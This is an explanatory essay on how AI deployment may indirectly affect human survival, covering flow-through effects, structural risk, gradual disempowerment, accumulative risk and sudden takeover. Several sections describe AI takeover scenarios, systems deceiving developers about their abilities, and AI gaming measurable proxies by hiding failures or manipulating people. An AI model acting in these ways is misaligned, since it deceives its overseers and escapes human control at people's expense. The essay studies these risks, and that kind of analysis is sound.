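# Flow-Through Effects of AI Deployment on Human Survival

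## What flow-through effects are and how their size is compared

A flow-through effect is an indirect consequence. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at UC Berkeley, explained that if A affects B and B affects C, then A indirectly affects C. Here A is the deployment of artificial intelligence (AI), and B is a system that people live in, such as the economy, the news or the relations between states. C is the chance that humanity survives and keeps its prospects, which the effect can raise or lower.

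A direct failure has no B. The AI system itself malfunctions, or someone misuses it, or it pursues the wrong goals, and people come to harm without any social system in between. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give a plain example: a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and collides with something. They also give a good example of the indirect kind. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Suppose AI gets so good at sorting sensor data that one state can track its rival's missile submarines. The rival can no longer count on its weapons surviving a first strike, so in a crisis it has a reason to escalate early, even if all it wants is to defend itself. If a war follows, AI raised the risk of it, and yet no AI system malfunctioned and perhaps none took part in the fighting. (Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains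 to be seen how plausible this is.)

Which of the two threatens human survival more depends partly on their size, which is hard to compare. Some of the difficulties came up early, in an argument about charity.

### From bednets to AI research

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *Flow-through effects*, a May 2013 post on the charity evaluator's blog. He had mostly good effects in mind. When a donor pays for bednets, for example, the people who sleep under them stay healthy and are better able to contribute to society and help others. Karnofsky wrote that if people tend to do good when they gain more control over their lives, the indirect benefits of a gift might swamp the direct ones. He was similarly positive about economic development in general, guessing that it was at least as likely to reduce global catastrophic risks as to worsen them.

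*Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013) is the transcript of a phone call that August between Karnofsky and four other people interested in comparing causes. The terminology was still unsettled, and when Robert Wiblin, one of the four, used "flow-on effects" to mean flow-through effects, somebody asked whether he meant something different. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, wanted much more research into the long-run effects of things like poverty relief. Karnofsky agreed that the questions were important but doubted that hours spent on them would produce an answer he could trust.

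Seven years later, Critch and Krueger (2020) applied the term to AI in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They survey twenty-nine directions of technical research and ask how progress in one affects the others. Their scheme is based on delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines. The simplest case is one person and one AI system (single/single). The next cases are one person with many systems and many people with one system, and the last is many people with many systems (multi/multi). Within each case, they distinguish between the human ability to comprehend the systems, to instruct them and to control them. They expect discoveries to flow from the simple cases to the complicated ones, and from comprehension to instruction to control.

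Deploying AI systems can cause harm even when the research behind them is useful. Suppose researchers make a breakthrough in single/single delegation, and several companies release systems that each serve their own customer very well. Many people and many systems now act on one another, which is the multi/multi case, and nobody has worked out how that case behaves. The research will help later researchers, but it has caused harm in the meantime because companies released products before anyone understood how they would interact. Critch and Krueger therefore recommend separating the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment when tracing flow-through effects.

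Critch's example in the interview is transparency research, which lets people see what an AI system is doing internally and can cause harm even though it seems to be purely safety work. An institution that understands its systems better can direct more of them at once, and rival institutions can do the same, so they race. Each understands its own systems, but none understands how all of them interact, and people suffer pollution or some other side effect of the whole. Critch did not conclude that researchers should stop, and he worried about colleagues who became unproductive from fear of inventing the wrong thing. Karnofsky treated flow-through effects mainly as a reason to expect more good than one could count, while ARCHES treats them at least as much as a reason to look for side effects. ARCHES also describes social conditions that make a disastrous deployment more likely.

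### Problems X and Y

The comments under Karnofsky's post include an attempt to quantify flow-through effects. Karnofsky had concluded that because progress on one problem often helps with others, donors should worry less about picking the most important problem and more about where they can get something done. Nick Beckstead, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did not see how this followed. If solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, he would expect it to have ten times the flow-through effects too, other things being equal, so the ranking of the problems would not change.

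Karnofsky answered with an example. A donor has a 10% chance of solving Problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving Problem Y, which would save a million. Each person saved has a 1% chance of later trying to solve whichever problem is left, with about the same odds of success as the donor.

In direct effects alone, working on Y saves 1,000 expected lives and working on X saves 100. But solving X would save 1,000 people, and about ten of them would go on to attempt Y. Each would have a 0.1% chance of success, so solving X brings roughly a 1% chance that somebody solves Y. Karnofsky wrote that with this effect included, working on X is better by about a factor of ten.

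The arithmetic doesn't seem to support the factor of ten. A 1% chance of saving a million people is indeed worth 10,000 expected lives, ten times what Y offers directly. But that chance only appears once somebody has solved X, and the donor solves X only one time in ten. The indirect part is therefore worth 1,000 expected lives, and X comes to about 1,100 in all. (The likeliest explanation is that the 10% dropped out of the sum.)

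| | Problem X | Problem Y |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's chance of solving it | 10% | 0.1% |
| Lives saved if solved | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected lives, direct | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected lives, through the other problem | about 1,000 | about 1 |
| Total | about 1,100 | about 1,001 |

So Problem X still wins, but only by a tenth, and the two problems would tie if 0.9% of the people saved tried the other problem instead of 1%. Even after the correction, Problem X's indirect effect is ten times its direct effect, which is enough to change the order.

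Beckstead objected that Karnofsky's example contains only two problems. If the donor solves Y, a million people live, and ten thousand of them work on X with a 10% chance each of solving it, which is enough to solve X a thousand times over. Nearly all that effort is wasted, so the indirect column for Y shows a single life. The real world does not run out of problems in this way. If the example had an endless supply of problems like Y, every person saved, in either case, would go on to save ten more in expectation. X would then be worth 1,100 and Y 11,000, restoring the original factor of ten in favour of Y. Beckstead thought that, by and large, indirect effects are roughly proportional to direct ones.

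Direct and indirect good need not be exactly proportional. He called the amount of indirect good that comes with each unit of direct good the "flow-through ratio". It will be higher where the people who benefit are well placed to help others. In his formula, which he described as very crude, the promise of a cause is the product of its tractability, its room for more funding, the size of the problem and the flow-through ratio, along with whatever else matters. If the ratio is the same for every cause, it cancels out of any comparison, and one can rank causes by their direct effects alone.

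Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, raised a different difficulty in the same thread. He agreed that indirect effects can be larger than direct ones, but wrote that showing they are good falls far short of showing they are large. He used wealth as an example. World output was then about $70 trillion a year, which he took to imply a stock of value of roughly $1,400 trillion. Because extra money helps people less the richer they are, even doubling that stock would fall well short of doubling how well people live. It might take an enormous amount of untargeted wealth creation to match one well-aimed health programme. The same caution applies to harms. Tracing a believable path from AI to a catastrophe shows that the path exists, but not how much risk it poses.

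Beckstead softened his view three days after his objection. He now thought an example like Karnofsky's could apply where success is "relatively on/off, and extremely world-changing", and that such cases were important to think about. Karnofsky granted that his model worked only in those cases, which he hadn't realized when he posted it. Human survival looks like one of them because humanity either survives or doesn't, so there is no general reason to expect the indirect effects of AI on survival to rise and fall with the direct ones.

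### Where accidents end and structure begins

Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord's later definition refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) quote both in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* and point out that they cover outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

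Critch and Krueger leave those cases out and consider only extinction, partly because it is more concrete and partly because almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes "extinction risk", the biological end of the species, from "existential risk", which also includes irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human power. It gives a gradual loss of power without any sudden catastrophe its own probability branch. The choice of definition affects the comparison a good deal, because a slow slide into powerlessness that leaves everyone alive adds a lot to the indirect side under the wide definition and nothing under the narrow one.

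AI risks had usually been sorted into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it for harm, as with faked video in a political campaign. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division covers only the last link of the causal chain. They added a structural perspective, which concerns how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. Their historical example is the European railways before 1914, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped bring on a war that many of them regarded as defensive. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

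Asking what would have prevented a harm helps distinguish accidents, misuse and structural risks. A more careful or more competent engineer would have prevented an accident, while changing the would-be attacker's motives or denying them access would have prevented misuse. In a structural case, changing any one person's behaviour leaves the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

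Accidents and misuse are both direct failures, and structural risk is roughly the harmful half of flow-through effects. (Zwetsloot and Dafoe say in passing that one could study structural benefits too.) The two categories overlap, because pressures such as competition and office politics can lead to a direct failure. When an Uber test car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the death an ordinary accident. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

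People also disagree about what the labels imply. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that "accident" sounds to him like an accusation when applied to a product already on sale (people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX), while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. The Uber crash fits either description. The choice of label therefore determines which category some of the risk is counted in.

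### Risk factors, and a sum

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* offers a way to measure an indirect effect without first settling what to call it. A risk factor, in his sense, is a condition that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers. Such a war might well leave humanity standing, but it could push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons, or towards inventing something worse. The size of a factor is the difference that it makes to the total probability of catastrophe. Write X for an existential catastrophe and f for the level of the factor:

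size of the factor = Pr(X | f is high) − Pr(X | f is low)

EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* adds the mirror image, a security factor, which makes catastrophe less probable. The subtraction then comes out negative.

Ord's subtraction measures a factor's effect only if it compares two worlds that are alike except that somebody has increased the factor in one of them. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* observes that if Y makes X statistically more probable, then X also makes Y more probable, so conditional probabilities cannot distinguish a risk from a risk factor. A reply in the same discussion, drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, recovers the direction of causation by asking what would happen to X if somebody changed Y.

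Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to existing AI systems. In one of their paths, recommendation algorithms lead to political polarisation, which leaves legislatures unable to agree on laws against pressing dangers, so they handle pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change badly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not try to work out AI's net effect on existential risk, but the example shows that an indirect effect could be large because it touches many risks at once.

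Suppose, using invented figures, that the total risk of existential catastrophe this century is 10%, with 2 percentage points coming from direct failures of AI and 8 from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and everything else. If AI deployment also damages politics in the way just described, and this raises every risk by 30%, the total rises from 10% to 13%. The indirect effect adds 3 percentage points, more than the 2 from direct AI failure.

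Beckstead's proportionality does not apply here, because the 3 points depend on how much danger the world already faced, most of it unrelated to AI. If AI systems never failed directly, the same damage to politics would still add 2.4 points.

The sum's most doubtful assumption is that the effect reaches every risk equally. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves expect AI to do little to magnify natural risks such as asteroids, beyond weakening the general ability to respond. If the 30% applied to direct AI failure and only half of the other risks, it would add 1.8 points, and direct failure would again be the larger. The sum also assumes that at most one of the risks could strike, which makes little difference while the numbers are small. It also leaves out anything AI does to make people safer, and a security factor of the same strength would subtract 3 points.

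The Uber problem also arises in this example. Of the 3 added points, 0.6 are extra direct failures, because bad politics also allows badly tested AI systems to be deployed. Sorting by the last link counts those 0.6 points as direct, which gives 2.6 points of direct failure against 2.4 points of indirect harm and reverses the order. Measuring how much risk would disappear along with each cause puts the indirect effect ahead again, by 3 points to 2.6, with the 0.6 counted on both sides. Both methods are defensible, so two people could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about which danger is larger.

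An effect that raises all risks by the same percentage adds more risk than direct AI failure was contributing only if that percentage is greater than direct failure's share of the total. In the invented case that share is 20%, so a 30% increase is enough. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* reports Ord's estimate of total existential risk for the century as 1 in 6, and his estimate of the risk from unaligned AI as about 1 in 10. If all of that 1 in 10 is direct failure, its share is 60%, and a 30% increase would add 5 points to the total, half of what AI contributes directly. Even 5 points may be too high, because Ord's figures are meant as best guesses at the actual chance of catastrophe and so presumably include indirect effects already. If the 1 in 6 already includes a 30% increase, that increase accounts for a little under 4 points of it.

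Ord offers these numbers only as orders of magnitude, so comparisons based on them should not be given much weight. It is also unclear which outcomes his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that he does not seem to define "unaligned" exactly, and that he gives no other estimate for AI. If the figure includes systems that turned out badly because rival companies or states rushed, then some of what looks like direct failure is already a flow-through effect.

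## The case that slow social harm is the larger danger

One can blame the Uber crash on the car or on the pressure its engineers felt. Critch and Krueger account for both by sorting risks into two tiers. The first contains the ways the world might come to deploy an AI technology that humanity cannot survive. The second contains social conditions that make such a deployment more likely. People who think slow social harm is the larger danger mostly have these conditions in mind, though the tiers are hard to separate.

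### Unsurvivable technology and the conditions that invite it

Critch and Krueger use the word "prepotent" for an AI technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and that nobody could then stop, even if everyone alive wanted to. Such a technology needn't be smarter than people in every area. A virus can kill a large animal just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. A prepotent technology needn't be harmful either. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined one that builds infrastructure for everybody's health and education. A prepotent technology is "unsurvivable" if it brings about conditions in which the human species cannot live.

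Critch and Krueger expect a prepotent technology to be unsurvivable unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to prevent that. Their reason, which they call the Human Fragility Argument, is that humans need breathable air, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Many changes to the planet would therefore kill people and leave machines running. Any particular change is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is much higher.

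They divide the first tier by who built the technology and what those developers knew and intended. There may have been no single team behind it. If there was, the team may not have realised that the technology was prepotent, or may have wrongly believed that people could survive it. The team may have known the danger but lost control of the technology to thieves, a careless colleague or the system itself. Or it may have deployed the technology on purpose, out of malice or indifference.

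The case they call uncoordinated development, in which no single team builds the prepotent system, matters most for the slow view. In their example, one group runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks some key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm, and the first group's system learns about it and acquires the missing ability. This makes the system prepotent, and neither group has made it safe.

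The second tier has four conditions, and Critch and Krueger don't claim the list is complete. In a development race, teams take time and money away from safety, and a losing team may deploy something dangerous out of desperation. Economic displacement leaves most people with nothing to trade for their own preservation. Human enfeeblement means people's mental or physical abilities decline as machines do more for them, and they may then mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. Finally, people may become unable to discuss the danger sensibly. Too many false alarms could make them stop listening, or the subject could become partisan, as climate change has. Researchers might keep their findings secret for fear of spreading dangerous knowledge, or the topic might sound too much like science fiction.

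Economic displacement can lead to the first tier without any further mistake. Critch and Krueger describe autonomous corporations, which idealistic people might set up to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Some of these later move into mining, oil and forestry and supply the others with raw materials. If together they can sustain and expand an economy without people, people lose their leverage as workers and customers. The machine economy itself may then be prepotent, although nobody decided to deploy it and nobody was responsible for its safety.

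Conversely, an AI technology that people could survive when it was released may become unsurvivable because they have since grown weaker, for example through a war that destroyed resources or their ability to cooperate. The AI system behaves the same way, and only the society around it has changed. Critch and Krueger give this a couple of lines, but it is perhaps the purest case of a social harm determining whether an AI system is deadly.

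### What markets leave undone

Critch and Krueger did not rank these risks by likelihood, but Critch said in the interview that he thinks the most likely ones mostly come from uncoordinated development. He added that such risks are hard to define and that he doesn't know how to solve them.

Critch argues that customers, whether individuals or other companies, won't pay for an AI system that doesn't do what they want. He therefore expects the work of making one system serve one owner to attract plenty of talent and investment, whether or not anybody worries about extinction. His example is the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict which films a user would like, which he regards as an alignment problem that a company had a financial reason to solve. He thinks companies will make their products robust for the same reason. Transparency wasn't yet profitable when he spoke in 2020, but he thought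 it would be within ten years or so.

Nobody gets paid in the same way to make sure that the combined effects of many such systems, with different owners, are ones people can live with. Critch compared the result to pollution. Someone who drives to work gets there on time and bears only a tiny part of the harm from the exhaust, so everybody drives. He also described a patient who needs to see a neurologist. One office books the appointment, another is supposed to get the insurer's approval but doesn't, the doctor could have noticed but didn't, and the patient gets a large bill. Everyone involved wanted the patient to get care, and nobody in particular is at fault. Critch expects companies to face a lot of justified anger over harms that are obviously theirs to prevent. He worries about harms for which responsibility falls between three companies or three industries, or between states.

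Solving alignment, the profitable problem, also brings on the premature deployment that ARCHES warns about, because a company can't sell a powerful AI system until it learns to direct it. Critch therefore thinks that progress in alignment leaves less time to solve the neglected problem, much as alignment researchers used to say that progress in AI capabilities left less time to solve alignment.

The ranking of the two dangers depends on Critch's first premise, and some invented figures can illustrate how much. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a sudden takeover if developers fail to make AI systems serve their owners, and a 10% chance of a slow catastrophe from the systems' interactions if they succeed. If developers have a 90% chance of success, the overall risk is 5% for the sudden takeover and 9% for the slow catastrophe. If they have a 70% chance, the risks are 15% and 7%. The two are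 equal when the chance of success is five in six. Someone who accepts everything Critch says about shared responsibility could therefore still rank sudden failure first, if they are less confident than he is that markets will solve the problem of the single owner. Customers pay for behaviour they can check, so a system that deceives its developers about its abilities or safety, a possibility Critch and Krueger themselves list, might still sell very well.

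In support of the premise about interaction, Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which happened because competing traders were using automated trading systems. They also cite cases where people coordinated well, such as the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They don't predict which pattern AI will follow, and argue only that it would be wise to prepare for the worse one.

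### Getting what people can measure

Critch assumes that each owner gets what he wants. Paul Christiano described a slow failure in which owners get something subtly different. The first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. You can find out by trial and error what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning works by trial and error, so Christiano expected it to improve faster at the first kind of task than at the second.

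People would then direct AI systems using measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force would try to reduce reported crime, and a company would try to raise profits. This would work for a while, because reported crime falls when there is less crime. Later, the easiest way to reduce reported crime would be to hide the police's failures, and the easiest way to raise profits would be to manipulate customers and regulators. People would notice some of this and correct the measures. But society would become too complicated for people to correct them on their own, so they would hand that work to AI systems, which would also aim at something measurable.

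Christiano thought there might be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals, and looking prosperous is itself easy to measure. In the end people would have no real ability to influence where their society is heading. (The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and the end there is much more abrupt.)

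### Six claims about lost influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most systematic case for the slow view, in six claims. (Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, is one of the colleagues, so the two works are not independent.)

They first claim that economies, states and cultures are currently fairly well aligned with people, meaning only that these systems broadly produce what people want. They stress that nothing guarantees this. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas, mostly acting in their own interests, have built and maintained a supply chain. These workers supply the coffee because the customer can pay, and he has money mainly because he can do useful work.

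The second claim is that two things keep the systems aligned. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence matters more. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Even the worst regimes needed human police, who could refuse orders.

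The third claim is that both kinds of influence therefore weaken if AI systems do the work. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers. The fourth claim is that some institutions already reward behaviour that is bad for people, and that AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, and an ideology that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited how harmful an idea could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea going without people. As a small example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the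 text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, takes on a similar manner after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, as the researchers acknowledge, but the pattern spread because machines could easily reproduce it.

The fifth claim is that the systems affect one another, so harm to one can spread to the rest. This is a reply to the hope that governments will restrain companies, or that voters will restrain governments. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with taxes on AI companies. People have an income again, but the economic problem has become a political one. They depend on the state for that income, which gives it more power over them, and it needs them less because it no longer relies on their work for revenue.

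The sixth claim, the conclusion, is that if all these systems drift away from people's interests together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and at the extreme they can't keep themselves alive. Companies, officials and private individuals adopt AI because it is useful to them, and the drift can occur even if every AI system follows its instructions exactly and none plots against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions will not be enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

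The argument depends most on the second claim. Losing their role as workers is a disaster for people if they have kept their influence mainly because institutions needed their labour, but it may be bearable if laws, habits and the vote protect that influence more than Kulveit and colleagues think. They remark that the importance of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen what happens without it. That is fair, but it also means that they cannot point to a case where it disappeared. Their closest example is states that live off oil instead of taxes.

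### A series of smaller shocks

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI system causes an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or ruins its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until another event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She notes that Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which seems to rule out accumulative catastrophes by definition. She sees no reason to accept this restriction, and compares accumulating AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but may add up to something serious.

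Her example is a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made rational public discussion almost impossible, and criminals use internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to break into homes. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who have begun to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

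Then somebody uses AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust anyone who tries to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions they weren't designed for. Each government is too busy at home to help abroad, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

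None of the five harms would have destroyed civilisation alone, and a healthier society might have survived the attack on the grids. The hypothesis is appealing because it considers how the harms interact, but those interactions also make it hard to test. Kasirzadeh answers the complaint that it is too complicated to be useful by saying that the world is complicated, and that researchers could simulate such interactions and look for early warnings. She leaves that work to others, so for now the scenario shows how the harms could combine but not how likely that is.

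All four accounts describe a slow danger, but they don't describe the same one.

| | What goes wrong | Must individual AI systems fail their owners? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger on uncoordinated development | Many systems together change the Earth, and nobody can stop them | No | Extinction |
| Christiano's slow scenario | AI systems pursue what people can measure | Yes, in ways the owners can't easily see | Lasting loss of influence |
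| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions no longer need people | No | Lasting loss of influence, possibly extinction |
| Kasirzadeh | Separate harms weaken society until a shock arrives | No, misuse is enough | Collapse |

The two endings would look different to anyone living through them. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the power goes out and governments fail. In the milder version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve while people lose their say, so a government that watched only for signs of breakdown would miss the loss. The two scenarios may also interfere with each other, since a collapse that shut down power grids on three continents would presumably shut down much of the machine economy too.

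The disagreement about misalignment affects what would help. Better methods for making AI systems serve hard-to-measure goals would do much to prevent the failure Christiano describes. By Critch's reasoning, successfully aligning AI systems with their individual owners could make things worse, at least for a while, because it speeds up deployment.

Of these writers, only Critch says outright that the slow danger is more likely. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of eventual disempowerment substantial without comparing it to the risk of a sudden takeover, and Kasirzadeh asks for equal attention to both. Much of this literature argues that people have neglected the slow danger, which could be true even if the sudden one were larger.

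### One path through the graph

Slow harm might also matter by making other dangers worse, and the links in this argument are easier to examine one at a time. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw a graph that connects the present effects of AI, through various risk factors, to the known sources of existential risk. One path runs from recommendation algorithms through polarisation to deadlocked legislatures, and it can end in a pandemic that the government handles badly.

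A government that saw this coming might try to regulate the recommender systems, but companies can resist. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give an example from February 2021, when the Australian government proposed making platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, so the government still won some concessions.

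The graph shows which links are possible but not how probable they are, and this matters more for longer paths. Suppose a severe pandemic is certain, a government in a united country has a 20% chance of botching the response, and polarisation raises that chance to 30%. Suppose also that recommender systems cause a fifth of the increase, or 2 percentage points. If one botched response in a hundred led to an existential catastrophe, recommender systems would add 0.02 percentage points to the risk, or 1 in 5,000, and it would take fifty paths of that size to add one percentage point.

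I made these numbers up to be moderately pessimistic, and somebody else could defend numbers ten times as high. The last link is the most uncertain. Most pandemics leave the great majority of people alive, however badly governments handle them, so this path leads to extinction only if the disease is far worse than any in recorded history, perhaps an engineered one. The argument for a large total effect has to rest on the number of paths, and on polarisation weakening the response to many dangers at once. The graph makes that plausible, but we can't determine from it whether all the paths together raise existential risk by 30% or by 0.3%.

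### From lost influence to extinction

Under the wider definitions of existential risk, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues holds even if nobody dies. To show a threat to survival, they need one more step, which they treat briefly. They write that disempowerment would be global and permanent and that human flourishing takes a lot of resources, so the outcome could plausibly be extinction or something like it. But flourishing takes far more resources than survival, and a few million people living badly would be a terrible loss rather than extinction.

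Their account of how people might lose even basic necessities is more detailed. AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers could stop maintaining the infrastructure people depend on because other customers pay better. A simplified case shows that this can happen while people get richer. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of all income falls from 100% to 2%, so their income doubles. Suppose also that the amount of land is fixed and rent always takes a tenth of all income. If people now spent everything they had on land, they could rent only a fifth of it. If they kept spending a tenth of their income on it, they could rent 2%.

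In this example, however, people must already have lost most of the land, since rent is 10% of all income and they receive only 2%. If they had kept it, they would be collecting the rent or growing food on it. AI systems can't price people out of food altogether until people have sold their property or a government has taken it from them. And if a small group of rich humans kept the land while everyone else starved, that would be an atrocity, but the species would survive. The economic route to extinction therefore also depends on a political failure in which the courts and the police stop protecting even the owners. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that the state could fail in this way, but extinction still requires several of their claims to hold in a strong form.

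Critch and Krueger describe a way people could die that doesn't depend on prices. A machine economy that doesn't depend on people could poison the air or heat the planet as a side effect, and owning a farm wouldn't protect anyone. They expect this to happen unless the leading autonomous corporations coordinate to protect the environment and to provide, or at least allow, something like social assistance. This is the Human Fragility Argument again, and it is the best reason to think that a loss of influence would be fatal.

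This argument has a weakness, though. Critch and Krueger say that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system would probably be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily chosen planet would be. But the machine economy wouldn't be arbitrary, because it would grow out of companies that had served human customers under human laws, on a planet that starts out habitable, and some of those constraints might last. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the odds of survival depend on how much effort people put into safety, and they don't estimate them. They can say, however, that people can't correct a mistake once the machine economy is prepotent. Even a small yearly change in the atmosphere would then make the planet unsurvivable if it continued for long enough.

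Collapse would not necessarily lead to extinction. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a shock can now reach every country, but it doesn't show that every country would fail to recover, and the world's economies did recover from COVID-19. Her scenario would probably have to include a nuclear war or an engineered disease to kill everyone, in which case the slow harms would be risk factors for an existing danger.

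Critch and Krueger also mention, but set aside, the possibility that humanity dies out even though it could have prevented this at every point. They don't count a technology that leads to this outcome as unsurvivable, because people could have survived it. Yet a slow decline might well take this form, with people still able to change course but failing to agree to do so in time.

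## The case that sudden loss of control is larger and slow harm gets corrected

People who rank a sudden loss of control above slow social harm have two separate reasons. The first is that AI systems good enough to replace people everywhere could also seize power, so the sudden disaster would come before the gradual one had run its course. If the systems were loyal instead, they would warn people about the gradual one. The second is that slow harm gives people time to notice it, fight over it and pass laws against it. A society that can still change course may well do so, and many people think it would. Someone can accept either reason and reject the other, and few people hold both.

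### Replacement and takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. They think companies are scaling up systems that they don't understand and won't be able to restrain, and that a superintelligence, an AI smarter and more capable than people, would almost inevitably come into conflict with humanity and win easily. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

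*Book Review*, a sympathetic discussion of the book, limits the claim to superintelligence built under conditions and with techniques close to today's. If somebody builds it that way, everyone dies, though the reviewer would add "probably". A December 2025 review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called the thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Slow social harm falls under the third question, since a good deal could go wrong in that time.

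In the slow scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions stop needing people because AI systems do the work of clerks, managers, police and soldiers. Systems that can do all that can presumably also plan a military campaign, run a weapons factory and command troops. If they had goals of their own that gave them a reason to seize power, they could do so without waiting through the years of contracts, reorganisation and politics needed to finish replacing the workforce.

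This inference has a gap, because thousands of specialised systems could together do most human work even if none of them could seize power alone. They would have to conspire, and a hospital chain's scheduling system may share no goals with a foreign army's logistics system. People might also lose much of their influence well before AI can do everything.

Even if the takeover would come first, it need not be the larger danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a sudden takeover is 10%, and that if it doesn't happen the chance of a slow catastrophe is 20%. The slow catastrophe can only occur in the 90% of cases where people got past the takeover, so its overall probability is 18%, which is still the higher of the two. Write p for the chance of a takeover and s for the chance of a slow catastrophe if there is no takeover. The slow danger is larger when

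s(1 − p) > p

For anyone who puts p at one half or more, the left side can't be bigger, because s can't exceed 1. Yudkowsky and Soares put p well above one half. For someone who puts p at 10%, the ranking depends on whether s is above or below about 11%. Estimating s means asking what would happen in a world whose AI systems do what their owners want.

### An adviser who tells the truth

Critch's 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes such a world, in which everybody dies. Companies buy software to help their managers and find that it can do the managers' work. The firms that automate most make deals and deliver goods faster, so the others have to automate too. The automated companies supply one another until this "production web" needs nothing from outside, as in the machine economy that Critch and Krueger had described.

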